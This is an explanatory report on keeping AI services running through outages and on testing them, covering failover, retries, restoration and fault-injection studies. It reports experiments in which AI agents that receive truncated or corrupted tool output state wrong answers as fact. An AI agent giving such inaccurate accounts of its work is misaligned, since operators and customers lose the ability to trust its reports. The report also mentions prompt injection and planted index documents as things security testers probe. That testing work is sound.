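The last row uses a figure from *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of AI outages since January 2025. Among disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud service that the provider relied on. A cloud failure affects two providers only if both use that cloud, so this figure does not measure β. Providers gave no cause in 95% of their status reports, so the registry does not allow a better estimate.

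The NRC lists design, environment, service conditions and maintenance as factors that can link failures. Two AI services could share a serving program, a data centre, a surge in demand or a team that installs the same faulty setting on both. In the example, reducing the share of failures that affect both services from 10% to 1% would help more than finding providers that fail half as often. The more reliable providers would still leave 1.8 hours of downtime.

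A second model provider also doesn't prevent failures in the rest of the assistant. If the insurer adds one with the same 99.5% availability, and the two providers share a tenth of their downtime, the assistant's annual downtime falls from 70 hours to about 31. The gateway, login system and retrieval index cause 26 of the remaining hours. A new program to switch between providers would add almost nine hours if the insurer needed one and it was down 0.1% of the time. Brooker (2019), an engineer at AWS, warns in *When Redundancy Actually Helps* that redundancy can do more harm than good.

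### Loading times and spare accelerators

A replacement for a failed model takes time to start. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion.

Once a model's weights are on the server's own disk, loading them is a small part of the startup, though copying them there over a network can take much longer. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) started a 7-billion-parameter model on a server that had never run it, and loading the weights took 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds. Most of the rest was spent compiling the model for the chip, working out how much memory it needed and starting the serving software.

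Many of the steps in starting a model give the same result on every server. Kim and colleagues stored those results for other servers to reuse and prepared the remaining software in advance, which cut the startup time of six models from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reusing 34 megabytes of compiled code shortened startup by 27 seconds. An operator should back up the compiled code with the model weights, and sign the code because servers will run it.

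Restarts are common in large installations. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), at Nvidia, recorded 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on a cluster with about 150 replicas, or roughly one per replica every three days. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes. In at least 77% of cases, the GPUs stayed healthy and only the software failed.

*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* proposes keeping a second copy of the serving software idle on the same GPUs, where it shares the weights already in memory. In tests with four models, the standby copy took over in 4.6–6.2 seconds, compared with 80–157 seconds for a restart. It uses 4–8 GiB of memory per GPU. It cannot help when the GPU fails, so the operator still needs spare capacity on other machines.

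Without enough spare capacity, one failure can slow the service for everyone. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues ran two replicas under a load that one could not carry alone, then stopped one of them. During the 148 seconds it took to restart, the median wait for the first token rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20 seconds. With a standby copy, the failed replica returned before the other became overloaded.

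The more replicas a system has, the smaller the share of its capacity it must keep in reserve. If one of two replicas fails, the other has to do twice as much work, so neither should normally run above half its capacity. With four replicas, each survivor takes on a third more work, so each can normally run at 75%. The insurer, with two replicas, would have to buy twice the accelerators it needs, while an operator with ten would need only about 11% more.

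### Recovering interrupted answers

A request that was running on a failed replica also loses its key-value cache, so another replica has to reprocess the prompt and any text already generated. In simulations by Cao, Han and colleagues (2026) in *LUMEN*, an average of 24–29 seconds passed between the arrival of an interrupted request and the first token of its second attempt. These requests were only 2.7% of those in the affected period, but the average wait for all requests rose from 1.2 to 4.7 seconds because the remaining replicas were busier.

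LUMEN shortens recovery by copying each request's cache to the memory of another replica that is not too busy. While the failed replica reloads its full model, it runs a small one that drafts tokens for another replica to check. In prototypes, LUMEN cut recovery time by 50% with four replicas and 64% with eight. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) reports that KevlarFlow recovers in 29–35 seconds, about 20 times faster than existing systems, by continuing at reduced capacity while the full system restarts.

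Copying caches takes memory, and according to *GhostServe* (2026), the cache can exceed 300 gigabytes for very long inputs. Making a copy may be worthwhile for an agent that has worked on a claim for half an hour, but the insurer can repeat a short question about burst pipes.

### When a different model takes over

When one provider fails and a gateway switches to another provider's model, the new model needs the whole conversation to continue it. Pandey and Singh (2026), whose company sells gateway software, simulated 750 provider failures in *ContinuityBench*. When the gateway forwarded the full history, 99.2% of the replacement model's answers correctly used a fact from earlier in the conversation. When the gateway forwarded only the latest message, almost none did. This comparison is weak because many applications already send the full history with every request.

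Even with the full history, the second model may answer differently from the first. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that changing the model for only the last turn of a conversation significantly changed the results, sometimes for the better. An average score can hide such changes. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), giving a model a system prompt tuned for another model lowered its accuracy by only 1.4% on average but changed about one answer in ten.

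Small differences between models can matter more for an agent. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that one model complied with its instructions 97.1% of the time and another 93.8%. An operator switching from the first to the second would see the violation rate more than double, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

A backup model might refuse to summarise a claim that describes a violent injury, even though the insurer's usual model handles such claims every day. The insurer should therefore test refusals separately, using difficult but legitimate requests and harmful ones that both models ought to refuse.

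The surrounding software may also depend on how one model writes its answers. If a claims program expects a date as "2026-12-05" and the replacement model writes "5 December", the program may reject the answer or store the wrong date. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a gateway fault that corrupted the data a model sent to a tool but still returned a success code. The operator should therefore check the content and format of each answer before other software uses it.

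If the provider also runs the embedding model, the outage stops document search too. Another company's embedding model cannot search the same index, because it represents meaning with different numbers. To keep search working during an outage, the insurer needs a second index built with another model, or an embedding model on its own server.

A second model is also a poor check on the first, because both may make the same error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74–0.82.

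### From timeouts to human work

The simplest way to keep working through an AI outage is to do the AI work ahead of time. Wu studied automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain, where many developers use AI to write trading programs. During OpenAI outages, the number of new trading programs fell by about a third, but existing ones kept trading as usual. Similarly, the insurer could use AI to draft answers to common questions in advance and publish them once an employee has checked them.

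For requests that need a live model, the operator first sets a timeout, the longest the application will wait. A single limit on the whole answer would cut off long answers even when the model is working normally, so it is better to limit the wait for the first token and the gap between later tokens. In InstantInfer's measurements, a running model began answering a 1,000-token prompt within 0.81 seconds. A ten-second limit on the first token would give the insurer ample margin, though a model that reasons before answering needs a longer one.

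After a timeout, the application can retry once or twice at most. If the employee's program, the gateway and the provider's software library each make three attempts, one question can become 27 requests. Pandey and Singh found that retrying at fixed intervals kept a fallback provider permanently over its rate limit. Waiting longer after each failure, with some random variation, solved the problem. If most requests are failing, a circuit breaker should stop sending them for a while, then try a few.

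An agent must not repeat an action just because it did not receive a reply. If the connection fails after the agent asks a database to pay a claim, a second request could pay the customer twice. The agent should attach a unique number to each payment so that the database can recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

Rate limits should reflect how much computing requests need, not just how many there are. The insurer could give each department a limit of tokens per minute and count both the input and the longest answer allowed against it. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) tested a policy that delays or rejects the most computationally demanding requests first. It never rejected short requests, and most of those it rejected were among the longest. A mild limit applied equally to all the longer requests rejected none, but the excess requests built up in a queue, and far fewer requests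 finished in time to be useful.

If demand still exceeds capacity, the operator should shed low-priority work. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) tested a policy that restricts low-priority requests, which made up 20% of the traffic. Near full capacity, the policy cut the median time to complete a request by 32–48%. It brought no benefit at lower loads, and under heavy overload one type of request took 30% longer. Shedding therefore helps when demand moderately exceeds capacity, but it cannot replace missing accelerators.

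*ProServe* (2025) points out that low-priority requests may never run under strict priority. The insurer could reserve a tenth of its capacity for them. Work that can wait, such as summarising old files, can stay in permanent storage until there is capacity to run it. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) stores waiting jobs this way, so a restart does not erase them.

When the main model is completely unavailable, a smaller local one can handle easier work. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on a single card. The insurer should keep this model loaded, or the first users will wait almost a minute. It should also limit the small model to tasks it has passed in tests, and tell employees which model is answering.

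The next fallback is to use fixed rules. The assistant can show the three policy documents that best match a question instead of generating an answer, and the plant can inspect its pumps on a schedule. These rules do not replace the plant's physical fail-safes.

The last fallback is to have people do the work, but few organisations have enough staff to replace a busy model. If an insurer's assistant answers 300 questions an hour and an employee needs six minutes for each, the insurer would need 30 people. It should decide beforehand which questions they will answer first, so that a customer with a flooded kitchen gets help before one comparing prices for next year.

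### Restoring a known good state

Fallbacks give the operator time to restore the normal system. Restoring the model's weights alone is often not enough, because many failures arise in the surrounding software or its configuration. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by people running open models themselves and traced most of the difficulty to the software environment, configuration and deployment. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 serious incidents at Microsoft, about 60% of which arose in the serving software, according to GhostServe.

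The operator can restore the system in this order:

1. Stop automatic deployments, which might reinstall the fault, and save the logs and other evidence.
2. Use those records to find when the problem began, and choose a verified version from before that time.
3. Restore the container images, drivers and serving software, and replace any credentials that an intruder may have copied.
4. Restore the weights, system prompt, filters, tool definitions and settings from one signed manifest, and check their hashes.
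5. Restore a retrieval index that matches the embedding model, then add the documents that have changed since.
6. Run the approval tests through the normal gateway, and let users back in gradually so that waiting requests do not overload the system.

The fifth step can create a privacy problem. Last week's index may contain a medical file that the insurer deleted yesterday, or let an employee who has changed departments read old claims. The operator has to reapply deletions and current access rights before anyone uses the index. The operator must also exclude any false documents that an intruder added.

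Restoring an AI agent's memory after a failure does not undo emails or payments it has already sent. The operator's staff should therefore also compare the agent's logs with outside records, such as the bank's, before letting it resume.

Staff decisions and checks may take longer than loading the model. Suppose the insurer needs 10 minutes to notice a fault and 15 to choose a version. Copying and starting a 70-billion-parameter model takes 5 minutes, restoring the index takes 25, and testing takes 15. The total is 70 minutes, so the insurer would miss a one-hour recovery time objective even if the model loaded instantly.

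A customer needs to make its own backups even if its provider also makes them. AWS says that even when it manages a storage service, customers remain responsible for backing up, versioning and replicating their data. At least one copy should be out of reach of the administrators' everyday accounts, so that an intruder who steals the password to one of them cannot delete it. A customer that uses a provider's model cannot store the weights, but it can keep its prompts, test questions and unfinished tasks elsewhere. If the provider has retired the approved version, the customer will need these materials to approve another.

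### Whether to use several providers

A second provider is most useful when the first has a local fault. GitLab's *Apdex SLO violation for inference_anthropic in asia-northeast1* (2026) describes a problem at Anthropic in one Asian region that slowed or broke AI features on GitLab's software development platform for about four and a half hours. Switching to another region or provider might have kept those features working.

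The customer can choose among several kinds of backup. For example, the insurer could use the same model through two services, since Anthropic's status page for November 2026 lists Claude on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds separately from its own interface.

| Backup | Main advantage | What could still stop both services |
|---|---|---|
| The same model through another cloud | Prompts should need few changes | A faulty model release or a government order |
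| Another developer's model | Avoids faults in the first model | A cloud, network or data centre that both use |
| An open-weight model on the insurer's own server | Works without an outside provider | The insurer's own login system or network |

Shared infrastructure is often hard to see. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes how a faulty update in June 2025 stopped many Google Cloud services. Several services at Cloudflare, a separate company, then failed because they depended on affected storage. A customer using one company's services as a backup for the other's would have lost both.

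The shared part may also be a tool that the models use. Anthropic reported that a fault in Microsoft 365 disrupted Claude's access to customers' email and calendars for more than 24 hours from 12 to 13 November 2026. A customer that switched to another model could have had the same problem, because that model would still have needed Microsoft's service to read the email.

The backup provider may also lack capacity after a large outage, when many customers switch at once. Tauschek warns that their traffic and automatic retries can overload the remaining provider. The insurer should ask whether its contract reserves capacity. Sending 5% of normal requests to the backup would keep the connection and credentials working, but would not show that the backup can handle all of them.

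Each provider also adds security work. Because both may receive customers' questions, the insurer must assess two companies, negotiate two contracts and guard against leaks by two sets of staff. It must also protect more access keys. A gateway that holds all of them is an attractive target, as the LiteLLM compromise showed, and an attacker who took it over could disable both the main service and the backup. Storing the backup's key in a separate system and giving it its own spending limit would reduce this risk.

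For questions about policy terms, the insurer probably does not need a second provider, because employees can search the documents themselves for a few hours. It can spend the money on its gateway and login system instead. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent scans has a stronger case for a backup, especially at night, when few radiologists are on duty. It could run a tested second model on its own server to avoid sending patients' scans to another company. It could also keep a radiologist on call in case both models fail.

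## How is resilience tested, and what do the tests show?

A hospital that keeps a backup model on its own server has to make the main model fail to find out whether the backup will take over, because the design alone cannot show this. It also needs separate tests of whether the backup can handle a full night's scans, whether staff can rebuild it from a stored copy, and whether an intruder could disable both models at once.

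| Test and its question | What testers do | What they measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load test: how much work can the system handle? | Send realistic requests at a rising rate | Waiting times, errors and correct answers | Correct answers within the time limit at twice the normal peak |
| Software fault injection: does it cope with a broken part? | Stop a program, delay a reply or return bad data | Time to detect the fault, time to recover, wrong answers | An alarm within a minute and no bad data accepted |
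| Hardware fault injection: does it detect damaged hardware? | Flip bits in a test copy or disconnect a card | Share of faults detected, loss of accuracy | The checks catch every flip that changes an answer |
| Regional failover drill: can another site take over? | Redirect all traffic away from one region | Failed requests, time to switch | The other region carries the full load within the recovery time objective |
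| Timed restoration: can staff rebuild the system? | Erase a test system and restore it from backup | Time taken, data lost, results of the approval tests | Both recovery objectives met and the approval tests passed |
| Adversarial testing: can someone make the model misbehave? | Write misleading inputs and hidden instructions | Share that succeed, harm each could do | No unauthorised action, even if an answer changes |
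| Penetration test: can an intruder get in? | Attack servers, accounts and networks with permission | Weaknesses found, how far the testers got | The testers cannot reach the weights or customers' data |
| Tabletop exercise: do people know what to do? | Talk through an invented incident | Time to decide, missing contacts and powers | Every decision has a named person who is reachable |

The operator should write down its own pass marks before the test, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

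Past incidents are the best guide to which faults to inject. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* reports that most failures in 156 serious incidents at Microsoft arose in the serving software, and about 40% of those were timeouts. Timeouts therefore made up roughly a quarter of all the incidents, so a delayed reply is a better first fault to inject than a destroyed data centre. Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of the incidents. People had to discover the rest, and a drill that starts with engineers already responding doesn't test that step.

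### When an agent's tools fail

Many faults in an AI agent's tools are undramatic, such as a database returning half the rows or a web service not answering. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately caused nine kinds of fault. They gave agents 30 tasks that required tools such as a file system, a database and a local web server, and targeted one tool in each run. The agents used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones. The table shows five of the nine faults.

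| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Truncated data did the most harm because it looked normal. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file, and the agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A denied permission stopped most agents from finishing, but they usually reported the denial, so a person could have stepped in.

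The recovery rate alone would have been misleading. Haiku gave the correct answer in 63% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 68%, but Haiku stated a wrong answer as fact in 19% and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. An insurer choosing between them for claims work should care more about how often each model states a wrong answer as fact.

Two remedies reduced false answers overall but did little about truncated data. An instruction never to invent values cut false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with truncated data they rose from 38% to 40%. A second model, together with program code that compared the agent's figures with the tools' outputs, cut false answers to 10.8% overall but only to 32% with truncated data, because these checks were triggered by error messages and truncated data produces none. A simple check in the surrounding software would probably do more. If the database sends a row count with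 every result, the application can reject any result that has fewer rows than the count.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents flagged a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. They also flagged a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the test environment produced errors of its own.

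Those fault-free trials are as important as the others because they provide a baseline. Two runs of the same task without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Without that figure, a tester who saw 60% of runs end as expected after a timeout might blame the timeout, although the agent varies almost as much when there is no fault. Of the four faults Kraishan tried, only removing a tool entirely clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

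Testers also have to confirm that the fault took effect. In 118 of Kaynar's runs, the agent never used the faulty tool. Truncation occurred in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row. Kaynar and colleagues counted all these runs, so their figure of 38.3% is probably too low for runs in which the data were incomplete. Kraishan excluded the 226 trials in which the fault never occurred.

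Neither study included the strongest models available in late 2026, so operators should repeat the tests with the model they use. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool for this, which records an agent's real tool responses and then reruns the task with one of them altered. Five agents each passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%, but the rate with out-of-date data stayed at 30% or 40% with every fix tested.

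Testing interrupted actions requires a different set-up, because testers must know what the outside system did as well as what the agent reported. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software at set points around actions such as updating a support ticket, and kept a separate record of every change to the target system. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 200 trials on each operating system where the action was requested again after a crash, three simpler versions of the software performed it twice in 117 cases, while the full version never did.

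The full version gave each action a unique number, kept a permanent list of actions in progress and checked the target system after a crash. When Xu switched off that check, no action happened twice, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. An insurer with only the unique numbers would avoid paying a claim twice, but somebody would still have to ask the bank whether the claim had been paid.

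With this protection, the full version completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not close an action unless evidence had been saved, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved.

### When the server stays up but the answers get worse

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that looks for faults that appear only when several people use a model at once. Fuzzing means sending a program many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. GRIEF varies the timing and overlap of requests as well as their content. In early runs on vLLM and SGLang, it found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the developers have confirmed 10 of them.

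The most worrying bug, in the key-value cache, corrupted answers. The researchers sent maths problems to an 8-billion-parameter model alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug, with ten trials of each. The answers stayed stable in the first two conditions. In the third, the server kept running and returned fluent, well-formatted answers, but some had the wrong result. Neither an uptime monitor nor a quality test that sent one question at a time would have detected the problem.

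A second experiment measured how long eight clients waited for responses from a small model. The model completed 3,618 of their requests, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. Then another client began sending valid requests of a particular kind, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the original clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors, and its speed returned to normal when the extra client stopped.

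Operators can look for both problems by combining a load test with a quality test. The insurer could send its assistant 200 questions with known answers, first on a quiet system and then during realistic traffic, and compare the results. Some differences will be harmless, because batch size affects rounding. GRIEF separates these from bugs by replaying the request and examining the first token that differs. If the original and new tokens were almost equally probable, it treats the difference as rounding. If the original token was very unlikely in the replay, something other than rounding changed the answer.

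### Stopping a worker and flipping a bit

The simplest hardware test is to stop part of the system while it is answering requests. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) describes a test on Mixtral-8×7B, a model that divides its work among specialised parts of the network. The model was running on 16 GPUs and receiving 50 requests a second when the testers stopped one worker process. A conventional system restarted everything and produced no text for about 64 seconds. Tarragon, which reroutes the work and restores the affected caches, paused for 0.3–0.4 seconds. In a similar comparison, *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports a recovery time of 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart.

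These are large improvements, but a process that stops completely is among the easier faults to detect. Tarragon checked its workers every 10 milliseconds, and the conventional system had no failure detection. A chip that calculates wrongly but still responds would pass such checks. The Tarragon test also measured the speed of the output rather than its correctness, so an operator should add questions with known answers to such a test.

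Huang and colleagues tested that second kind of fault by flipping one bit per answer in three models on 13 tasks, repeating every question ten times. Average accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on maths and programming. On multiple-choice tasks, a flip during the first token did the most damage, because that token was usually the answer. Later flips had almost no effect, so a test that injected only late faults would have made the models look nearly immune on these tasks.

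### What a clean result proves

Suppose a test of 300 independent trials produces no failures. This does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer when there are more than about 30 trials.

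| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An operator that holds a failover drill every quarter has only four results after a year. Even if all four drills succeeded, the results would be consistent with a failure chance as high as 53% for the next one. Engineers have other reasons for confidence, such as knowing how the system works, but the drills alone are weak evidence. A single failure also raises the upper bound on the failure rate considerably, to about 1.6% for one failure in 300 trials.

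The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Sending one question 300 times at temperature zero is closer to one trial than to 300. Xu's 200 trials produced no repeated actions, which would put the upper bound on the rate of repeated actions at 1.5% if the trials were independent. But the trials drew on at most 42 distinct actions, and counting them as 42 trials would raise the bound to about 7%.

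The trials must also resemble real use. If the plant tests its pump model only on summer readings, the bound does not cover winter, when colder oil changes the vibration.

A failure rate measured on random inputs does not predict how a system will withstand attackers, because they do not choose inputs at random. Suppose one input in a million makes an insurer's AI assistant reveal another customer's file. A random test of 300 inputs has a 99.97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Attackers also learn from each failed attempt. A report on an adversarial test should therefore state how long the testers worked, how skilled they were and what they knew about the system. For example, "two specialists with the system prompt found nothing in ten days" is more informative than a failure rate.

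### Threat-led penetration tests under DORA

An ordinary penetration test usually looks for technical weaknesses in one system. DORA requires some financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test, which is much broader and imitates a targeted attack on the whole organisation. Article 26 (reproduced in Springlex, 2022) requires these firms to run one at least every three years on the live systems that support their critical or important functions, though the authorities can adjust the frequency.

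The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains how the test works:

1. The firm forms a small control team, which is normally the only group of staff that knows about the test, and chooses the functions to include.
2. An outside company studies who might attack the firm and how. This usually takes about four weeks.
3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team may give them information or access so that they can try the next stage.
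4. Afterwards, the testers and the firm's defenders replay the attack together, and the firm plans its repairs.

The main results are how far the testers got and whether the defenders detected them. The Commission describes the test as a learning experience, so a firm that stopped every attack would gain little if it learned nothing about its weak points.

The regulation's recitals do not mention AI. A model can come within the test's scope if it supports a critical function, as an insurer's payment model might, but the assistant that looks up policy terms would probably be out of scope. Testers could steal the key to an in-scope model's interface, alter its prompt or plant a false document in its index. The test shows whether an attacker can reach and misuse the model, but almost nothing about its accuracy, hidden backdoors or behaviour after a memory error. An insurer that wants the testers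 to try prompt injection should say so when it defines the scope.

DORA covers accidents under separate rules on continuity plans. Advisera's *Article 25* reproduces the requirement that tests of these plans cover outside suppliers' services where relevant and, for all but the smallest firms, the switch to backup systems. The tests must also challenge the plan's assumptions. For example, the insurer might assume that its second model provider will have spare capacity when the first one fails.

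### ETSI's specifications for assessing conformity

ETSI's baseline standard sets out what an operator should do but not how an assessor should check that it has been done. TS 104 216 is meant to cover this. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes TS 104 216 as a conformity assessment that ETSI was still developing when it released the baseline standard, so an operator should check its status before naming it in a contract.

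How closely such an assessment examines the model depends largely on the standard it follows. That standard sets no passing scores, so an assessor could confirm that the operator evaluated the model and still approve one that misses many pump failures. The operator can also ask the assessor to check the operator's own passing scores.

A second ETSI specification, TS 104 008, sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment of the security, quality and safety of AI systems. ETSI (2026) says that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. The method suits the pump model, which the plant may retrain several times between annual audits.

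### Public exercises for AI incidents

In a tabletop exercise, people discuss what they would do as an organiser introduces new events. On 13 June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first such exercise with companies on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). Participants worked through an attack on an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information between organisations. CISA later held a second exercise and planned to put the lessons into a playbook for handling AI incidents jointly (CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*).

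Other exercises have focused on governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber evidence, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a crisis involving AI.

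These findings are opinions about what would help, because participants in a tabletop exercise discuss recovery steps, such as restoring a server, but don't carry them out. Of RAND's three priorities, the written plan is the cheapest for an ordinary operator to act on.

The public exercises also tend to cover attacks and dramatic crises, which make up a small part of recorded incidents. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which did not involve an attacker. The true share without an attacker may be lower, because the analysis predates today's language models and attacks are more likely to stay secret. The figure is still a good reason to rehearse a mistake before an attack. In-Q-Tel's own exercise takes 60 minutes. In that time, the insurer could rehearse a failure in which a new retrieval index omits every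 policy issued since March, and ask who has the authority to switch the assistant off.

### Whether to test the live service

Testing a live system can cause an outage. The European Commission warns that threat-led tests may crash critical systems, block users, or lose, alter or disclose data, and it restricts such tests partly for this reason. A manager could reasonably ask why the company should expose customers to that risk when it could test a copy.

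Untested fallbacks are generally considered unreliable. Netflix engineers tested theirs with the Simian Army, a set of programs that deliberately caused failures in the company's running service. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice now called chaos engineering to it. Testing the running service is useful because test copies tend to differ from it in important ways, such as traffic, permissions and old settings. In July 2026, OpenAI's automatic failover moved too little traffic when a database lost capacity, and testing a copy with little traffic might never have revealed that problem.

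The reply is convincing for services that can tolerate a short interruption. If the insurer runs four live drills a year and each one goes wrong for ten minutes, it loses 40 minutes of service a year, less than a 99.9% availability target allows in a single month. The drills also let it discover faults while its engineers are watching. The insurer should test a copy first, then a small share of real traffic, and only then the whole service. Each live drill needs a limit at which someone stops it, such as 2% of requests failing, and a way to restore service that the engineers have already tried.

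The argument is much weaker if a failed test could injure someone. A hospital can switch off its urgent-scan model on a weekday to see whether the backup starts, with extra radiologists reading every scan in the usual way, but it should not do this at night. The plant can test the solvent pump's emergency shutdown with water in the pipes.

### A test plan for the pump-failure model

Some tests are the same wherever the pump model runs. Before launch, and after any change to the model, its software or its chips, the plant should replay recorded readings through the complete system. Most of these will come from healthy pumps and can be used only to measure false alarms. To measure missed failures, the plant needs recordings of bearings that failed. If it has 20 and the model detects them all, the model could still miss up to 14% of failures, so it is worth asking the manufacturer for more recordings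 or running worn bearings on a test bench.

The plant should also test the system with bad data, which the agents in Kaynar's experiment handled worst. Testers can freeze a sensor at its last value, delete half a day's readings or change the units. The system passes if it reports that it cannot make a prediction and fails if it reports that the pump is healthy, even if that happens to be true.

The remaining tests depend on where the system runs. The times in the table assume that the model detects a worn bearing about three weeks before it fails, so the plant can do without predictions for a day.

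| Test | Plant's own server | Provider's cloud interface | Gateway beside the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Send readings from every pump at once. Pass: each prediction arrives before the next reading. | Send a day's delayed readings together. Pass: the provider's limits do not block new ones. | Run the model for a day at the highest permitted temperature. Pass: no reading is skipped. |
| Fault injection | Stop the serving software, then fill the disk. Pass: an alarm within five minutes each time. | Replace the provider's replies with late, empty and outdated ones. Pass: the plant's program rejects them all. | Cut the power during an update. Pass: the old version starts by itself. |
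| Switchover | Turn off the main server. Pass: the second one takes over within 15 minutes and gives matching predictions. | Block the connection for a day. Pass: mechanics start inspections during the same shift. | Unplug the network for a week. Pass: predictions continue and every log entry arrives later. |
| Restoration | Rebuild an empty server from the stored copy. Pass: it meets the approval tests within 24 hours. | Reinstall the connecting program from backup. Pass: predictions resume within four hours. | Have one technician install a spare at night. Pass: it works within four hours. |
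| Attack | Attack the server from the office network. Pass: testers cannot read or change the weights. | Give testers a stolen-key scenario. Pass: the key cannot close work orders. | Give testers a spare gateway for two days. Pass: it refuses altered and outdated models. |
| Tabletop | The server fails on a Saturday and its administrator is abroad. | The provider withdraws the model with one day's notice. | All 20 gateways report a failed integrity check after an update. |

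The plant passes a tabletop exercise if the participants can name the person who decides, reach that person and explain how the pumps will run in the meantime.

A cloud customer cannot run every test itself. Only the provider can rehearse moving the service to another region, so the plant should ask when the provider last did this, how much traffic it moved and what went wrong. The plant also needs permission before its testers attack anything that belongs to the provider.

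A small plant could begin with the switchover tests, which require little more than a quiet period and someone to unplug equipment. It should repeat these tests every quarter and test restoration at least once a year. It should test each type of gateway hardware, because a result from one model may not hold for another. If the pump carries solvent, the plant should also trigger the independent shutdown while the whole AI system is switched off. The shutdown passes only if the pump stops safely without any signal from the server, the cloud or the gateway.
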